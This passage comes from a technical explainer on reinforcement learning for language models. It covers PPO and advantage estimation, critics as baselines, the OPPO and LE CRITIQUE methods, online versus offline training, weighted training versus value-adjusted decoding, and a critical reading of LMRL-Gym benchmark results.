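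Fresh samples may also contain good replies that the log lacks. If a solution has a probability of 1 per cent, 64 attempts have about a half chance of producing it at least once, and training on each success makes the next one more likely. But a solution with a probability of one in a billion is out of reach for online training too, unless partial successes receive some reward.

### One round of PPO

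*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and video games. The version for language uses four models: the policy, a reference model, a reward model that scores complete responses, and a critic that predicts V. Training changes only the policy and the critic. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

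A round begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes responses, the reward model gives each one a score R, and the training program converts the score into a reward for each token:

r_t = −η log [π(a_t|s_t)/πref(a_t|s_t)], plus R if t is the last token

Every token carries the same penalty as in OREO, and only the last token receives the score. (Papers on PPO usually write β for η.) According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), programs in practice calculate these rewards once, when the policy writes the response, and then hold them fixed. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected penalty per token is never negative, so longer responses lose more reward, which could discourage long reasoning. With η = 0.05 and an average divergence of 0.01 per token, a 100-token response loses 0.05 and a 1,000-token one loses 0.5.

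The next step is to calculate an advantage for each token. PPO does this with generalized advantage estimation, a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for simulated robots. It starts from the change in the critic's forecast over one token, plus any reward for that token:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

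The advantage is the sum of this change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The language-model version in *Back to Basics* (2024) sets the discount γ to 1, so λ controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the critic's next forecast. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from step t onward minus V(s_t).

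The four-token reply from the first section, in which the probability of success went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, shows the difference. With an accurate critic and no KL penalty, the advantages are:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| Second | −0.30 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| Third | +0.50 | +0.69 | +0.70 |
| Fourth | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At λ = 1, the harmful second token gets an advantage of +0.40 because this reply succeeded. But only 30 per cent of replies succeed after that token, so its average advantage over many samples is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, which is correct. At λ = 0, a single reply gives −0.3 if the critic is right.

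The policy then takes several training steps on the same batch. Let ρ_t be a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch (not the reference model). PPO maximises the average of

min[ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t]

where the clip function limits ρ_t to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the batch. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain, and if its advantage is negative, there is no gain in going below 0.08. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If a token with a negative advantage has somehow risen to 0.15, the full gradient still pushes it down.

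The KL penalty restrains the policy throughout training, while clipping limits how far one batch can move it. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot far worse than random. These experiments show why some limit is necessary, but they don't establish the best limit for text.

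Finally, training moves the critic's predictions towards the rewards that the responses actually earned. The policy then writes a new batch.

### What an error in the critic does

Suppose a policy opens its replies with word A or word B, each half the time. Replies that open with A succeed 80 per cent of the time and those that open with B succeed 40 per cent of the time. Training adjusts one number, A's raw score. A small increase in it raises log π(A) by half as much and lowers log π(B) by half as much. If b is the critic's prediction before the first word, the average update at λ = 1 is

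½ × ½(0.8 − b) − ½ × ½(0.4 − b) = 0.1

The prediction b drops out, so on average training favours A by the same amount whether the critic predicts 0, 0.6 or 1. The critic affects only the noise. The variance of an update from one sample is 0.05 if the critic correctly predicts 0.6 and 0.14 if it predicts 0, so training with the worse critic takes nearly three times as many samples to reach the same precision. A prediction used only for comparison like this is called a baseline. It adds no bias as long as it does not depend on the chosen token or anything that follows from it.

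Now suppose the critic overestimates replies that open with B, predicting that 90 per cent of them will succeed. At λ = 1 the average update is still 0.1. At λ = 0 the critic's prediction replaces the observed outcomes, so the update becomes ¼(0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025 and training favours the worse word. At λ = 0.95 the result depends on the length of the reply. If one token follows the opening, the update is 0.094, which is nearly right. If 100 tokens follow and the critic is equally wrong about all of them, the update is −0.024.

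An offline method that uses the same wrong value trains the model toward the wrong policy. With A and B equally common in the log and η = 0.1, correct values would give A a probability of 98 per cent and an expected success rate of 0.79. If B is rated at 0.9, A's probability falls to 27 per cent and expected success to 0.51, below the 0.60 of plain imitation. More training would bring the model closer to this policy. A critic is unlikely to be this wrong about a word that opens half the logged replies, but it could be about a rare one. A low η can then make the rare word likely, as a large β can in ILQL.

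PPO with a low λ makes the same kind of error, but its next batch contains more replies that open with B. Six in ten of those replies fail, and the critic learns from the failures. Schulman and colleagues consider bias generally worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise, while bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

The guarantee for λ = 1 holds exactly only for the first training step on each batch, because after that the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and clipping adds some bias. It also requires fresh samples. If a log contains B nine times as often as A while the policy uses them equally, the baseline terms no longer cancel unless an importance ratio corrects for the difference. Even an unbiased gradient improves only the measured reward, so it cannot correct a faulty reward model.

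### A critic that can see the answer

Many developers have stopped using critics. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) lists their drawbacks for reasoning tasks as extra memory and computation, and unreliable values on long texts. GRPO avoids these problems by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

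In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (August 2026) try to make critics worthwhile again. Their critic is a copy of the starting policy with a new output head for values. It trains for only 20 updates before the policy starts to learn. Every reward is 0 or 1, so they train the critic with a classification loss. This did slightly better than squared error in early tests, which is consistent with the argument for Q-SFT. The critic can train on each response up to twice, but only after it has predicted the values used for the policy's update. If it had already trained on a response's outcome, its prediction for that response would not be a valid baseline.

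The main experiments use λ = 1, so the token values do not change the average update and can help only by reducing noise, which is considerable. With eight responses per prompt and a success rate of 50 per cent, the average of the other seven has a standard error of 0.19, and doubling the group reduces it only to 0.13. Even a perfect average for the prompt would not reflect what has happened since the response began.

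The main idea is to give the critic information that the policy does not have. A baseline may use anything that does not depend on the current token, given the text so far, so it can use the correct answer, or the other responses to the prompt and their rewards. This makes the critic's task easier. In sudoku, for example, the task becomes comparing a half-finished grid with the solution, while the policy still learns to work without the solution.

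Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mixed reasoning puzzles, sudoku, and predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The informed critic beat the ordinary one in all four comparisons, with the largest gain in sudoku, and beat the group average in all three comparisons that included it. The ordinary critic beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on the programs and worse on sudoku. So a critic that adds no bias can still be worse than using no critic, because noise early in training slows the rest of training.

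A second method, TETHER, guards against this by mixing the group average with the critic's prediction. It starts with the group average alone and, after each batch, shifts towards whichever mixture would have predicted the rewards best. It beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, including formal proofs, but still did worse than the group average on sudoku.

On the reasoning puzzles, λ = 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1. At this setting, the final reward keeps 40 per cent of its weight 8,192 tokens before the end, far more than at 0.95, the value used in the DQO experiments. Tests that compare only 0.95 with 1 can therefore miss a setting at which relying a little on the critic helps.

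The evidence is the reward during training, from two or three runs per method. The comparison with the group average did not use equal compute. For sudoku, the group-average runs used four eight-GPU machines and the critic runs used six. For the reasoning puzzles, the group-average runs used two machines and the critic runs used four.

### Token values without training a critic

The correct answer can also supply token values directly. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, published in May 2026, run the model over each finished response twice, once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once without. Let κ be a token's probability with the answer divided by its probability without it. A token that becomes more likely when the model knows the answer counts as evidence that the response is heading towards it. The estimated chance of success starts near the group's success rate,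 and each token changes it from V to

V′ = κV / (κV + 1 − V)

The token's advantage is V′ − V. At V = 0.5, a token with κ = 2 raises the estimate to 0.67, for an advantage of 0.17. At V = 0.95, the same κ gives an advantage of only 0.02. OPPO therefore concentrates credit on tokens that the model wrote while the outcome was uncertain.

The update that Li and colleagues present as Bayesian is only an approximation. Bayes' rule in this form divides the token's probability in successful responses by its probability in failed ones, but OPPO divides by its probability in all responses. Suppose a token raises the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. It is then four times as common in successful responses as in failed ones, but only 1.6 times as common as in all responses, so OPPO's formula gives 0.62. This error would remain even with a perfect scoring model, which Li and colleagues claim would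 make the update exact.

OPPO also does not identify mistakes within a successful response. Before a final normalisation, it makes every token's advantage positive if the response was correct and negative if it was wrong. In the four-token reply, the harmful second token would go from −0.3 to +0.3 and get three times as much credit as the helpful first token. But removing this rule lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems from 49.5 to 43.0 per cent, below GRPO's 46.4. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to tokens in wrong solutions earning credit because they fitted the correct answer.

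With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, OPPO scored 76.0 per cent on 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.8 per cent for GRPO. It also gained 3.1 points on AIME, or about one problem in 30. On MATH responses longer than 1,024 tokens, OPPO scored 62.8 per cent and GRPO 52.0, but the two were almost equal on responses of up to 256 tokens. Each training step took 35 per cent longer than with GRPO. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to score the tokens raised OPPO's accuracy to 77.4 per cent on MATH and 51.3 per cent on AIME, and made each step 95 per cent longer.

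The AIME figures are somewhat uncertain because a separate table on repeated sampling gives different first-attempt scores, 26.7 per cent for GRPO and 31.7 per cent for OPPO, with what appears to be the same model. The MATH scores in the two tables nearly agree, and the paper does not explain why the AIME scores differ. The experiments also do not compare OPPO with PPO, so they do not show that OPPO can replace a trained critic. OPPO needs a correct answer for every training problem, which a support chat does not have.

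### How much fresh samples help

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. The loss, IPO, needs no critic and widens the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected response until it reaches a set margin. The offline runs used pairs from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy wrote both responses and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one, so these runs used no additional human judgements.

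Online training still did better on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It generally produced better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were better than the best offline ones. The gap between the best policies was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so better tuning of the online runs does not explain the result.

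Tang and colleagues tested whether the fixed dataset loses because it covers too few kinds of response or contains too many poor ones, and found that neither explanation was enough by itself. Larger policies did not remove the difference either. The offline policies were better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, yet they wrote worse responses. This fits the argument that a model needs correction on its own mistakes, since ranking replies written by others does not teach it which errors it tends to make.

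In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller advantage for PPO over offline DPO. They trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on each of five preference datasets. PPO's average score across all skills was higher on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the method. With the best dataset, DPO raised the starting model's average from 56.8 to 61.0, and PPO raised it to 62.2. PPO also differs from DPO in using a reward model and a critic, so this comparison cannot isolate the value of fresh samples.

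Supporters of offline training can reply that a developer may collect data again. The support company could let its new model answer some customers, add those chats to the log and retrain. Tang and colleagues give this some support, since they found that offline training improved when the data came from a model close to the policy's starting point. OREO also kept improving over three rounds of sampling and training. Neither experiment measured how much of the online advantage a few rounds would recover. Developers who collect data in rounds also accept that fresh scores matter, so the remaining disagreement is about how often to gather them. PPO gathers them with every batch. A company that depends on real customers may manage it once a month, but its staff can then inspect the chats before training on them.

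## Should values weight the training or adjust the decoding?

After training a critic, the support company still has to use the critic's values to produce better replies, a step researchers call policy extraction. It can fine-tune the model on the log again with exponential weights, as Peng and colleagues did for robots. Or it can leave the behaviour model unchanged and adjust the token probabilities during decoding, as Snell and colleagues do in ILQL.

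In theory, both options target the same ideal policy. Adjusting the decoding computes it directly, while weighted training fits a network to it. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted training for a system that recommends puzzles to chess players.

The disagreement is therefore practical. Weighted training estimates the ideal policy from a sample of unequally weighted tokens, which makes it noisy. Adjusting the decoding avoids this noise, but it requires running a second network for every generated token and relies on the critic's values even for tokens that never occurred in the log.

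### Why exponential weights make training noisy

Fine-tuning computes each parameter update by averaging over a batch of tokens. When a few tokens have very large weights, they dominate the average, and the rest of the batch does little to reduce the noise. Statisticians measure this with the effective share of the data, which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. With an effective share of 10 per cent, an average over 1,000 tokens is about as noisy as one over 100 equally weighted tokens.

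Suppose the advantages follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average of exp(A/η) is then exp(s²/2η²), and the average of its square is exp(2s²/η²). The effective share is

exp(s²/η²) / exp(2s²/η²) = exp(−s²/η²)

This is 37 per cent at s = η, 1.8 per cent at s = 2η, and about 0.01 per cent at s = 3η. At s = 2η, half of the total weight falls on the 2.3 per cent of tokens whose advantages are more than two standard deviations above the mean. The critic has probably overestimated some of these advantages, since its errors can also produce high estimates.

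For text, the effective share may be lower than the formula suggests, because a few tokens in a reply matter far more than the rest. If 1 per cent of tokens have an advantage of 0.5 and the rest have an advantage of zero, the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.05. At η = 0.1, the formula then gives an effective share of 78 per cent, but the true share is 2.8 per cent.

Errors in V add to the problem with weighted training, but they cancel out when values are used to adjust the decoding. If the critic underestimates V for one text by 0.2, then at β = 1/η = 16 the recorded token there gets about 25 times its proper weight in training. The excess weight changes parameters that all other texts share.

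### What caps, normalisation and filters change

Developers can make the weights less extreme, but every way of doing so changes the policy that training aims for. The earlier example with three opening words, in which the rarest word, "Which", succeeds most often, shows by how much. At η = 0.1 the results are:

| Weighting | Restart | Sorry | Which | Expected success | Effective share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
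| Full exponential weights | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 22% |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 49% |
| Positive advantages only, equal weights | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 40% |

A cap more than doubles the effective share here, but it treats all tokens above a certain advantage as equally good, which favours common good tokens over rarer, better ones. A cap of 5 takes effect at an advantage of 0.16, so "Which", at 0.30, loses most of its lead. "Sorry" becomes the most likely opening even though it succeeds less often.

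Hard filtering keeps tokens with a positive advantage, gives them all the same weight and drops the rest. No single token can dominate, but the model no longer learns which of the surviving tokens is best. A token with an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.5, and a small error in V can move a token across the threshold. Since η no longer appears in the weights, lowering it has no effect, and the developer can only move the threshold.

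Normalisation usually means dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, which fixes s at 1. The effective share then depends only on the chosen η, at least for normally distributed advantages. But the weights no longer reflect how much reward is at stake. Early in training, when the critic's estimates differ mostly by chance, normalisation scales those chance differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

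Normalising each text separately is worse, because two possible tokens get the same pair of weights whether their values differ by 0.02 in one text or by 0.6 in another. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a robot-control method by centring the values at each state and dividing them by one scale for the whole batch. The paper warns that separate scales can amplify small differences at states where all the values are close.

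Some programs instead divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. This keeps the size of the updates steady but leaves the effective share unchanged, because a few tokens still have most of the weight. It also pulls small batches towards plain imitation. In a batch of one token, for example, the weight is always 1, however good or bad the token is.

### ILQL's test on one set of values

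Snell and colleagues extracted policies from their best value network in three ways, using the version of the picture game that penalizes yes-or-no answers. Adjusting the decoding reached a best score of −5.57, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across the settings they tried. Training with exponential weights reached −5.96, with a standard deviation of 2.82. Training with GOLD, which weights tokens by their probability under the current policy, reached −7.58, with a standard deviation of 0.61. They found weighted training somewhat unstable and considered noisy gradients the likely cause.

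Their appendix gives the score for every setting, and the picture there is less clear. With the same value network (τ = 0.7), the results were:

| β | Adjusted decoding | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.65 | −5.96 |
| 8 | −5.92 | −11.75 |
| 16 | −5.69 | −12.11 |
| Infinite | −5.57 | not possible |

At β = 4, weighted training was better by 0.69 points. Decoding's winning score of −5.57 came from an infinite β, the setting that lost every game of Wordle. Weighted training has no equivalent setting, because its weights would be infinite. The best decoding score with a finite β was −5.69, which reduces decoding's lead to 0.27. Each score has a reported margin of 0.13.

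Snell and colleagues also tried fewer settings for weighted training (three) and GOLD (four) than for decoding (12, counting three value networks). Weighted training did best at β = 4, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better still. Plain imitation, which corresponds to β = 0, scored −10.85, so the best β is above zero. They do not mention capping the weights, although Peng and colleagues had done so.

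The finding that weighted training is less stable is better supported. At the three values of β that both methods used, with the same value network, the standard deviation was 0.41 for decoding and 2.82 for weighted training. At β = 8 and β = 16, weighted training did worse than imitation that ignored the rewards. A possible reason is that, under the formula for the effective share, doubling β raises the share to its fourth power, so a share of 50 per cent at β = 4 would fall to 6 per cent at β = 8 and to 0.002 per cent at β = 16. In a game that deducts one or two points at a time, a one-point advantage multiplies a token's weight by 55 at β = 4 and by about 3,000 at β = 8.

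GOLD's scores varied little but were all poor, from −7.58 to −9.12, so a low spread alone doesn't make a method good. Overall, the test is a fair measure of convenience, because trying a new β requires one evaluation for decoding and a whole training run for weighted training, but it doesn't fairly measure the best that weighted training can do. It also covers only one game, one reward and a model the size of GPT-2 small.

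Being able to change β after training is useful in itself. On Reddit comments, where toxic replies lose up to 10 points, Snell and colleagues evaluated one value network at six values of β. Raising β from 4 to 32 improved the average score from −0.47 to 0, but the entropy of the comments, a measure of their variety, fell from 151 to 2. In a small study, people judged the comments at β = 4 to be more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons. At that setting, only 4 of 164 ratings called a comment toxic, compared with 43 of 159 for plain fine-tuning. A developer who wants variety can choose β = 4 and accept an occasional toxic comment. Comparing six settings with weighted training would have taken six training runs.

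### The case for a single trained model

Weighted training produces an ordinary language model, which generates text without the second transformer that ILQL needs. The extra computation for that transformer is minor in a research experiment, but a company that answers millions of customers has to run it for every reply.

A single model is also easier to work with after training. The developer can test it with the same tools as any other model, measure how far it has moved from the behaviour model, and train it further, for example with PPO on fresh conversations. An adjusted policy's probabilities come from two networks combined, so the developer would have to decide which one to train further.

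Adjusting the decoding means changing the probability of the next token, which requires a critic that scores individual tokens, as ILQL's does. If the critic scores only finished utterances, a developer can either draft several utterances and rank them, which is slow, or use the scores as training weights.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) uses the scores as training weights. Its method, STEP-HRL, trains one language model to play three roles in multi-step tasks: choosing the next subtask, choosing actions, and keeping a short written summary of progress on the subtask. When choosing an action, the model sees only the subtask, the latest observation and this summary, instead of the whole history.

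Training starts with plain imitation of expert demonstrations. The resulting model then attempts tasks, and the researchers add these attempts to the data. A separate critic for each role learns V and Q with ILQL's expectile method, but for whole utterances, using the model's internal state at the last token. Finally, the model imitates each utterance with a weight of exp(A/η), where A is the advantage, Q − V. The short summaries should make stitching easier, in line with Hong and colleagues' analysis of long histories.

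With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, STEP-HRL succeeded in 97.0 per cent of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.9 per cent for the best baseline. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it scored 75.2, compared with 65.1 for the best baseline. Exponential weights can therefore be part of a successful system with a model far larger than GPT-2. The weights' contribution is unclear, because Zhen and colleagues report that their model beat existing methods after imitation alone, before any use of values. The results also don't show whether values work better in training or at decoding, because no baseline applies the same values at decoding.

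Whole utterances may also suit exponential weights better than single tokens do, because no single token can get an extreme weight of its own.

### Evidence from robots and simulated control

The broadest comparison of extraction methods comes from Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. They used simulated robots and other control tasks, not text. Because their value-learning methods do not involve a policy, they could train the values once and then extract policies from them in three ways:

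- Weighted training imitates recorded actions with exponential weights.
- Gradient extraction adjusts the policy so that its actions move in the direction that raises Q, with a penalty for leaving the data.
- Sampling draws several actions from a behaviour model and takes the one with the highest Q.

Park and colleagues tested two value-learning methods in each of eight environments, tuning every extraction method separately, for a total of 15,488 runs. Gradient extraction matched or beat weighted training in 15 of the 16 combinations. On a walking task with varied, low-quality data and values from implicit Q-learning, weighted training scored 99, sampling 140 and gradient extraction 191. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. They conclude that nobody should use weighted training.

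That advice does not transfer directly to language models. Gradient extraction works because a robot can turn a joint slightly further, and the critic can be used to estimate whether that would help. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly in the same way. Sampling is the extraction method in the study that resembles text decoding, and its results against weighted training were mixed. It scored higher in nine of the 16 pairings and lower in six, and both methods scored zero in the other.

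Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted training is weak, and these reasons apply to text to different degrees. The first is that weighted training can only blend actions from the data, while gradient extraction can go a little beyond them. This matters less for text because the vocabulary is fixed and new replies come from new combinations of tokens.

Another reason is that weighting reduces the effective share of the data to a small fraction. This follows from the weights themselves, so it applies to text as well. On the smallest version of a maze data set, weighted training at β = 3 overfitted severely, with the loss falling on the training data but not on held-out data.

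The remaining reason may matter even more for text, where situations almost never repeat. Exponential weights are always positive, so if each situation appears only once in the data, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss by giving every recorded action a probability of 1, whatever its weight. Weighted training then becomes plain imitation, unless the network treats similar texts alike or training stops before the network memorises them. Language-model developers often train for only a few passes through the data, which reduces this risk somewhat.

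A second set of experiments favours using values while the policy acts. Park and colleagues let offline-trained agents continue learning from fresh experience on six tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many cases, the error hardly changed in recorded situations but fell in situations that the agents themselves reached. The offline agents had apparently learned about all they could from the recorded situations, and failed mainly in unfamiliar ones. Weighted training cannot correct such failures because its data doesn't include those unfamiliar situations.

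The researchers therefore tried adjusting each action when the policy is run, moving it a small step in the direction that raises Q. This needs one extra line of code and no retraining, and it beat both the unadjusted policy and sampling on many of the eight tasks tested. ILQL adjusts token choices during decoding in much the same way. In both cases, the benefit depends on the critic being more reliable than the policy in unfamiliar situations, and experiments on control tasks cannot establish that this holds for text.

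Many recent control methods first fit a model of the recorded behaviour, then train a policy on samples from that model, with weights that depend on Q. Hao and colleagues (October 2026) object to separating these steps because errors in the first carry over into the second. A similar objection applies to ILQL's decoding, because it also combines a fitted behaviour model with a separately trained critic.

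Their alternative, value-guided repulsion, trains the policy in one step. For each recorded state, the policy proposes several actions. Training pulls the proposals towards the recorded action and pushes them away from one another to keep them varied. At equal distances, a proposal with a lower Q repels the others more strongly, moving them towards better actions. Another term directly raises the proposals' Q.

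The fairest test of value-guided repulsion is against DriftQL, which pushes proposals apart by distance alone. Value guidance raised success from 60 to 74 per cent in a giant maze and from 25 to 58 per cent in a task with two cubes. Implicit Q-learning, which uses weighted training, reached only 4 and 6 per cent on the same tasks. But the scores for the older methods come from other papers, and implicit Q-learning used a simpler type of policy, so the weighting may not explain its low scores. Value-guided repulsion also requires a distance between actions and a direction in which Q rises, and tokens naturally provide neither.

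### Imitating the best of several candidates

The closest of these comparisons to language generation comes from *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to operate Android phones. The model looks at a screenshot and writes a command, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The critic scores whole commands. It is a small network on top of a frozen vision-language model, so value learning trains only about 1 per cent of the parameters.

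Their extraction method, best-of-N imitation, draws 16 candidate commands from the behaviour model for each recorded screen. The critic ranks them, and the policy imitates the best one if its advantage is positive. This is hard filtering, but it considers many possible actions at each screen instead of only the recorded one. In the three-word example, the best of 16 draws would be "Which" 81 per cent of the time and "Sorry" almost all the rest. Expected success would be 0.76, compared with 0.72 for full exponential weights, even though every imitated candidate has the same weight.

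Bai and colleagues used the same critic to compare extraction methods on shopping tasks. One alternative, REINFORCE, uses policy gradients to raise the probability of good candidates and lower that of bad ones.

| Method | Success (%) | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 25.0 | 0 |
| Weighted training | 19.4 | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5 | 7.15 |
| Best-of-16 imitation | 58.0 | 3.28 |

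The researchers suggest that weighted training failed because it stays too close to the data. The figures only partly support this. Best-of-16 imitation moved hardly any further from the data and succeeded three times as often, and an overly cautious policy should stay near the behaviour policy's 25 per cent, not fall below it. Noisy weights are at least as plausible an explanation. However, the drop amounts to about five of the 96 test tasks.

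Weighted imitation can work in this setting too. DigiRL, an earlier method that also uses it but estimates advantages differently, reached 47.6 per cent on the same shopping tasks without online training. The score of 19.4 therefore reflects one particular combination of critic and weights.

Best-of-N imitation keeps the main practical benefit of weighted training, a single model that needs no critic when it runs, and avoids extreme weights. But it relies on the critic's ranking of commands that nobody has tried on that screen, as decoding with ILQL does for tokens. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 4, 8 and 16, so the critic ranked commands well enough for more candidates to help in this range. The candidates are generated and ranked only during training, and the finished agent writes one command per screen.

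## Do offline values match online PPO on the same tasks?

Snell and colleagues did not include online training in their first experiments with ILQL. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) later tested ILQL, PPO and several simpler methods on the same eight text tasks in *LMRL Gym*. Each task has a fixed log of old games to learn from and a simulator for playing new ones. Snell and Levine, who had helped develop ILQL, are co-authors, so the team presumably knew how to tune it.

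### The LMRL-Gym tasks

Five of the eight tasks are games. In Maze, the model types moves and loses a point for each one that does not reach the goal. In Text-Nav, it finds some stale food in a ten-room house and puts it in the fridge. Maze and Text-Nav each come in two versions, one that gives the player's position and one that leaves it out, so there are ten settings in total. The other games are Wordle, full games of chess, and chess endgames with only a few pieces. The other three tasks are conversations: Twenty Questions, Guess My City (which also allows open questions), and Car Dealer, in which the model sells cars to buyers with different tastes.

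Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately filled the logs with mediocre play. In the maze, 85 per cent of the recorded moves are random, and each game stays inside one of three parts of the maze, so no game contains a good route from a distant start to the goal. The Text-Nav log mixes games from two players, each of which plays competently in one half of the house and acts randomly in the other. The Wordle player guesses at random two thirds of the time. For the guessing games, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations, and smaller models trained on those generated 100,000 more by talking to each other.

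All the trained models are versions of GPT-2. Car Dealer uses the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the guessing games use a medium one, and the other games use the smallest. ILQL and PPO both start from the behaviour model, so the PPO model has already been trained on the log before it plays its first game. Abdulhai and colleagues limited PPO to fewer than 100,000 samples.

The benchmark also includes a simpler offline method that trains Q to predict the discounted reward that followed in each recorded game. It then adjusts the behaviour model's token probabilities during decoding, as ILQL does.

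To make the tasks comparable, Abdulhai and colleagues set the lowest possible return to 0, the average return in the log to 50 and the highest return to 100, and interpolate linearly between these points. In Wordle, the log averages −4.12 and a strong scripted player, whose return is set to 100, averages −1.94. ILQL's −2.04 therefore becomes 50 + 50 × 2.08/2.18, or 97.7.

| Setting | Recorded games | ILQL | Observed returns | PPO |
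|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 1,240 | 99.9 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 1,240 | 76.3 | 52.4 | 42.4 |
| Text-Nav, position given | 2,500 | 91.8 | 71.9 | 87.1 |
| Text-Nav, position hidden | 2,500 | 83.7 | 71.6 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 1,000,000 | 97.7 | 94.9 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 625,000 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 97,756 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 100,000 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
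| Guess My City | 100,000 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 19,000 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

The chess scores look almost equal because the scale runs down to a return of −401. The model loses a point for every illegal move, and between a fifth and a quarter of its moves were illegal, so this setting mostly tests whether it can make legal moves. Applying the stated formula to PPO's raw returns gives about 26 in the maze with hidden position, not 42.4, and about 68 in Guess My City, not 49.9. ILQL's score in Guess My City should also be corrected, to about 81. These corrections change the gaps between methods but not which method won. The table gives no margins of error.

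### Bootstrapping against observed returns

ILQL and the observed-return method learn values differently, so comparing them tests whether bootstrapping is worth the added complexity. ILQL did better in six settings, and the observed-return method did better in four.

ILQL won by the most in Maze and Text-Nav, where it led by 12 to 25 points. Abdulhai and colleagues had built the logs for these tasks so that a model must combine parts of different games, and bootstrapping should help most with this. When the position was given, ILQL lost an average of 6.97 points per game, compared with 6.84 for a perfect player.

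Outside these tasks, bootstrapping helped little or not at all. ILQL was 3 points ahead in Wordle and 1 point ahead in chess. It was 4 points behind in both the endgames and Twenty Questions, 11 behind in Car Dealer, and 13 behind in Guess My City (6 by the stated formula).

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping is harder to scale to more complex language, but the results only partly fit this explanation. Text-Nav describes each room in ordinary sentences, and ILQL did best there. The chess endgames use bare notation, yet ILQL won only 56.7 per cent of 645 test positions, while the method using observed returns won 69.3 per cent. Network size is another possible cause, since only the three conversation tasks used models larger than GPT-2 small, and earlier research linked value learning by regression to trouble in large networks. Separating the effects of language and size would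 require varying one of them while keeping the task the same.

The comparison between ILQL and observed returns also changes more than the training target, because ILQL is optimistic as well as bootstrapped. Abdulhai and colleagues set τ, which controls the optimism, to 0.99 in the maze and 0.7 everywhere else. If one recorded continuation in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V is 0.92 at the first setting but only 0.21 at the second, close to the plain average of 0.1. In the conversations, ILQL may therefore have gained little from multi-step learning while still passing errors back from token to token. Its values also had less influence on decoding there, with β at 4 compared with 16 for observed returns. The benchmark does not include a run with τ = 0.5, which bootstraps without optimism and would have helped to identify the cause.

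Bootstrapping can work on conversational tasks. Q-SFT, which also bootstraps, scored −13.1 in Twenty Questions, better than the −13.9 that LMRL-Gym reported for a method using observed returns, although differences in set-up between the two papers may explain some of the gap.

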